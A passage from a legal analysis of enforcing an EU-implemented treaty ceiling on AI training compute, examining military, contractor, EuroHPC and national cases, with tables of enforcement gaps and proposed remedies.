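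In the sixth case, French soldiers use 10^25 FLOP to train a model in a military data centre, and a year later the ministry gives it to a company that sells it to hospitals. EU law did not prohibit the run when the army did it, and Article 49 of the Charter forbids criminal punishment for conduct that was lawful at the time, so the Commission cannot punish the training afterwards. The AI Act applies once civilian use begins, but Besliu quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who objects that checking the model then is too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers trained it.

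The Commission can demand documents from the company and, under Article 93 of the AI Act, ask it to withdraw the model, but only if it finds grounds in the Act. The hypothetical ban on training provides no such grounds, because the training is finished. France is still answerable to the other Parties for the original run because the treaty applied to its army all along.

| Training run | Who can detect it | Who can order a halt | Who can punish | Who answers to other Parties |
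|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, model for sale | Treaty inspectors, Commission, Germany | Commission or Germany | Commission and German courts | Union and Germany |
| Company, internal research | The same, with more help from insiders | Commission or Germany | Commission and German courts | Union and Germany |
| Contractor for the defence ministry | Treaty inspectors and France | France | France, if it passes a law | Union and France |
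| EU supercomputer, mixed uses | Operator and treaty inspectors | Operator, EuroHPC or Commission | Commission and national courts, mainly against the users | Union and host state |
| Company in Poland | Commission and Poland | Commission or Poland, but Poland must cut the power | Commission and Polish courts | Union |
| Military model, later civilian | Treaty inspectors and France, then the Commission after release | France; after release, the Commission can act only on sales | France for the training, Commission for breaches after release | France for the training |

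### Which gaps better laws would close

The exclusion suggested earlier would exempt only training that the armed forces or intelligence services carry out themselves in facilities they control. As a second remedy, each member state could pass its own law applying the ceiling to whatever EU law leaves out. The table shows how each remedy would apply to different training runs.

| Gap | Kind | Would a narrower exclusion close it? | Would national laws close it? |
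|---|---|---|---|
| Too few officials to find and stop commercial runs | Political will | No | Only if governments also fund the authorities |
| The Court might annul the ban for purely academic runs | Competence | No | Yes, as a reserve |
| Contractors escape the ban | Drafting | Yes, for most states | Yes, if the state enforces the law against its own supplier |
| A project on an EU supercomputer relabels itself as defence | Drafting | Yes, unless the military controls the machine | Partly |
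| The Commission oversees EuroHPC, and police cannot seize its chips | Drafting | No | No |
| Poland refuses to stop a company | Political will | No | No |
| A ministry releases a model that its army trained above the ceiling | Drafting | Yes, if the law also bans the release | Yes, for the state that passes the law |
| Armies train in their own facilities | Competence | No | Yes, in states that pass one |

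A narrower exclusion would help most with contractors. The Commission could then inspect the French company and order it to stop, though France would probably sue. Estonia would have a stronger case than France because its army relies on contractors. The Union could accommodate such states by letting the treaty's technical body authorise a particular defence project above the ceiling. Estonia would have to convince that body, and under the draft the United States and China can each veto the authorisation.

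Because the exclusion alone would not keep a military model out of hospitals, the regulation would also have to forbid anyone to sell or host a model trained above the ceiling after the treaty took effect, whoever trained it. Article 114 plainly supports ordinary product rules of this kind, and the rule would remove much of the reason to train a commercial model under a military label.

The EuroHPC problem needs a separate fix. The regulation could give an authority in the host state the power to stop a run on a Union machine, and EuroHPC could agree in advance not to rely on its immunity. The Commission would still decide on fines for the users, but it would no longer be the only body able to investigate EuroHPC, its partner.

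National laws would matter most for armies. Recital 24 of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. Once the example treaty is in force, public international law forbids the army's training run, so this reason for keeping the Union out becomes a reason for France to pass a law that carries out the treaty. Without such a law, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS, excluding military AI from the Act leaves responsibility to the member states or, in the worst case, to the defence industry alone.

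Such a law should cover the ministry, its contractors and the intelligence services, and give an authority outside the ministry the right to enter their data centres and stop a run. It should not repeat the EU ban on commercial runs, because a national copy with different penalties or definitions would revive the dispute over pre-emption. It could apply to universities only if the Court annulled the EU rule.

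The French parliament could repeal that law in a crisis, and the Commission could not go to court to stop it. The other Parties would then have to rely on their inspectors and on pressure from the United States and China. The Polish army would have made no promise, and the other Parties would have less influence over it, except through its supply of chips. American companies design most of those chips, and under the treaty the United States would by default refuse to sell them to the army of a country that had not joined.
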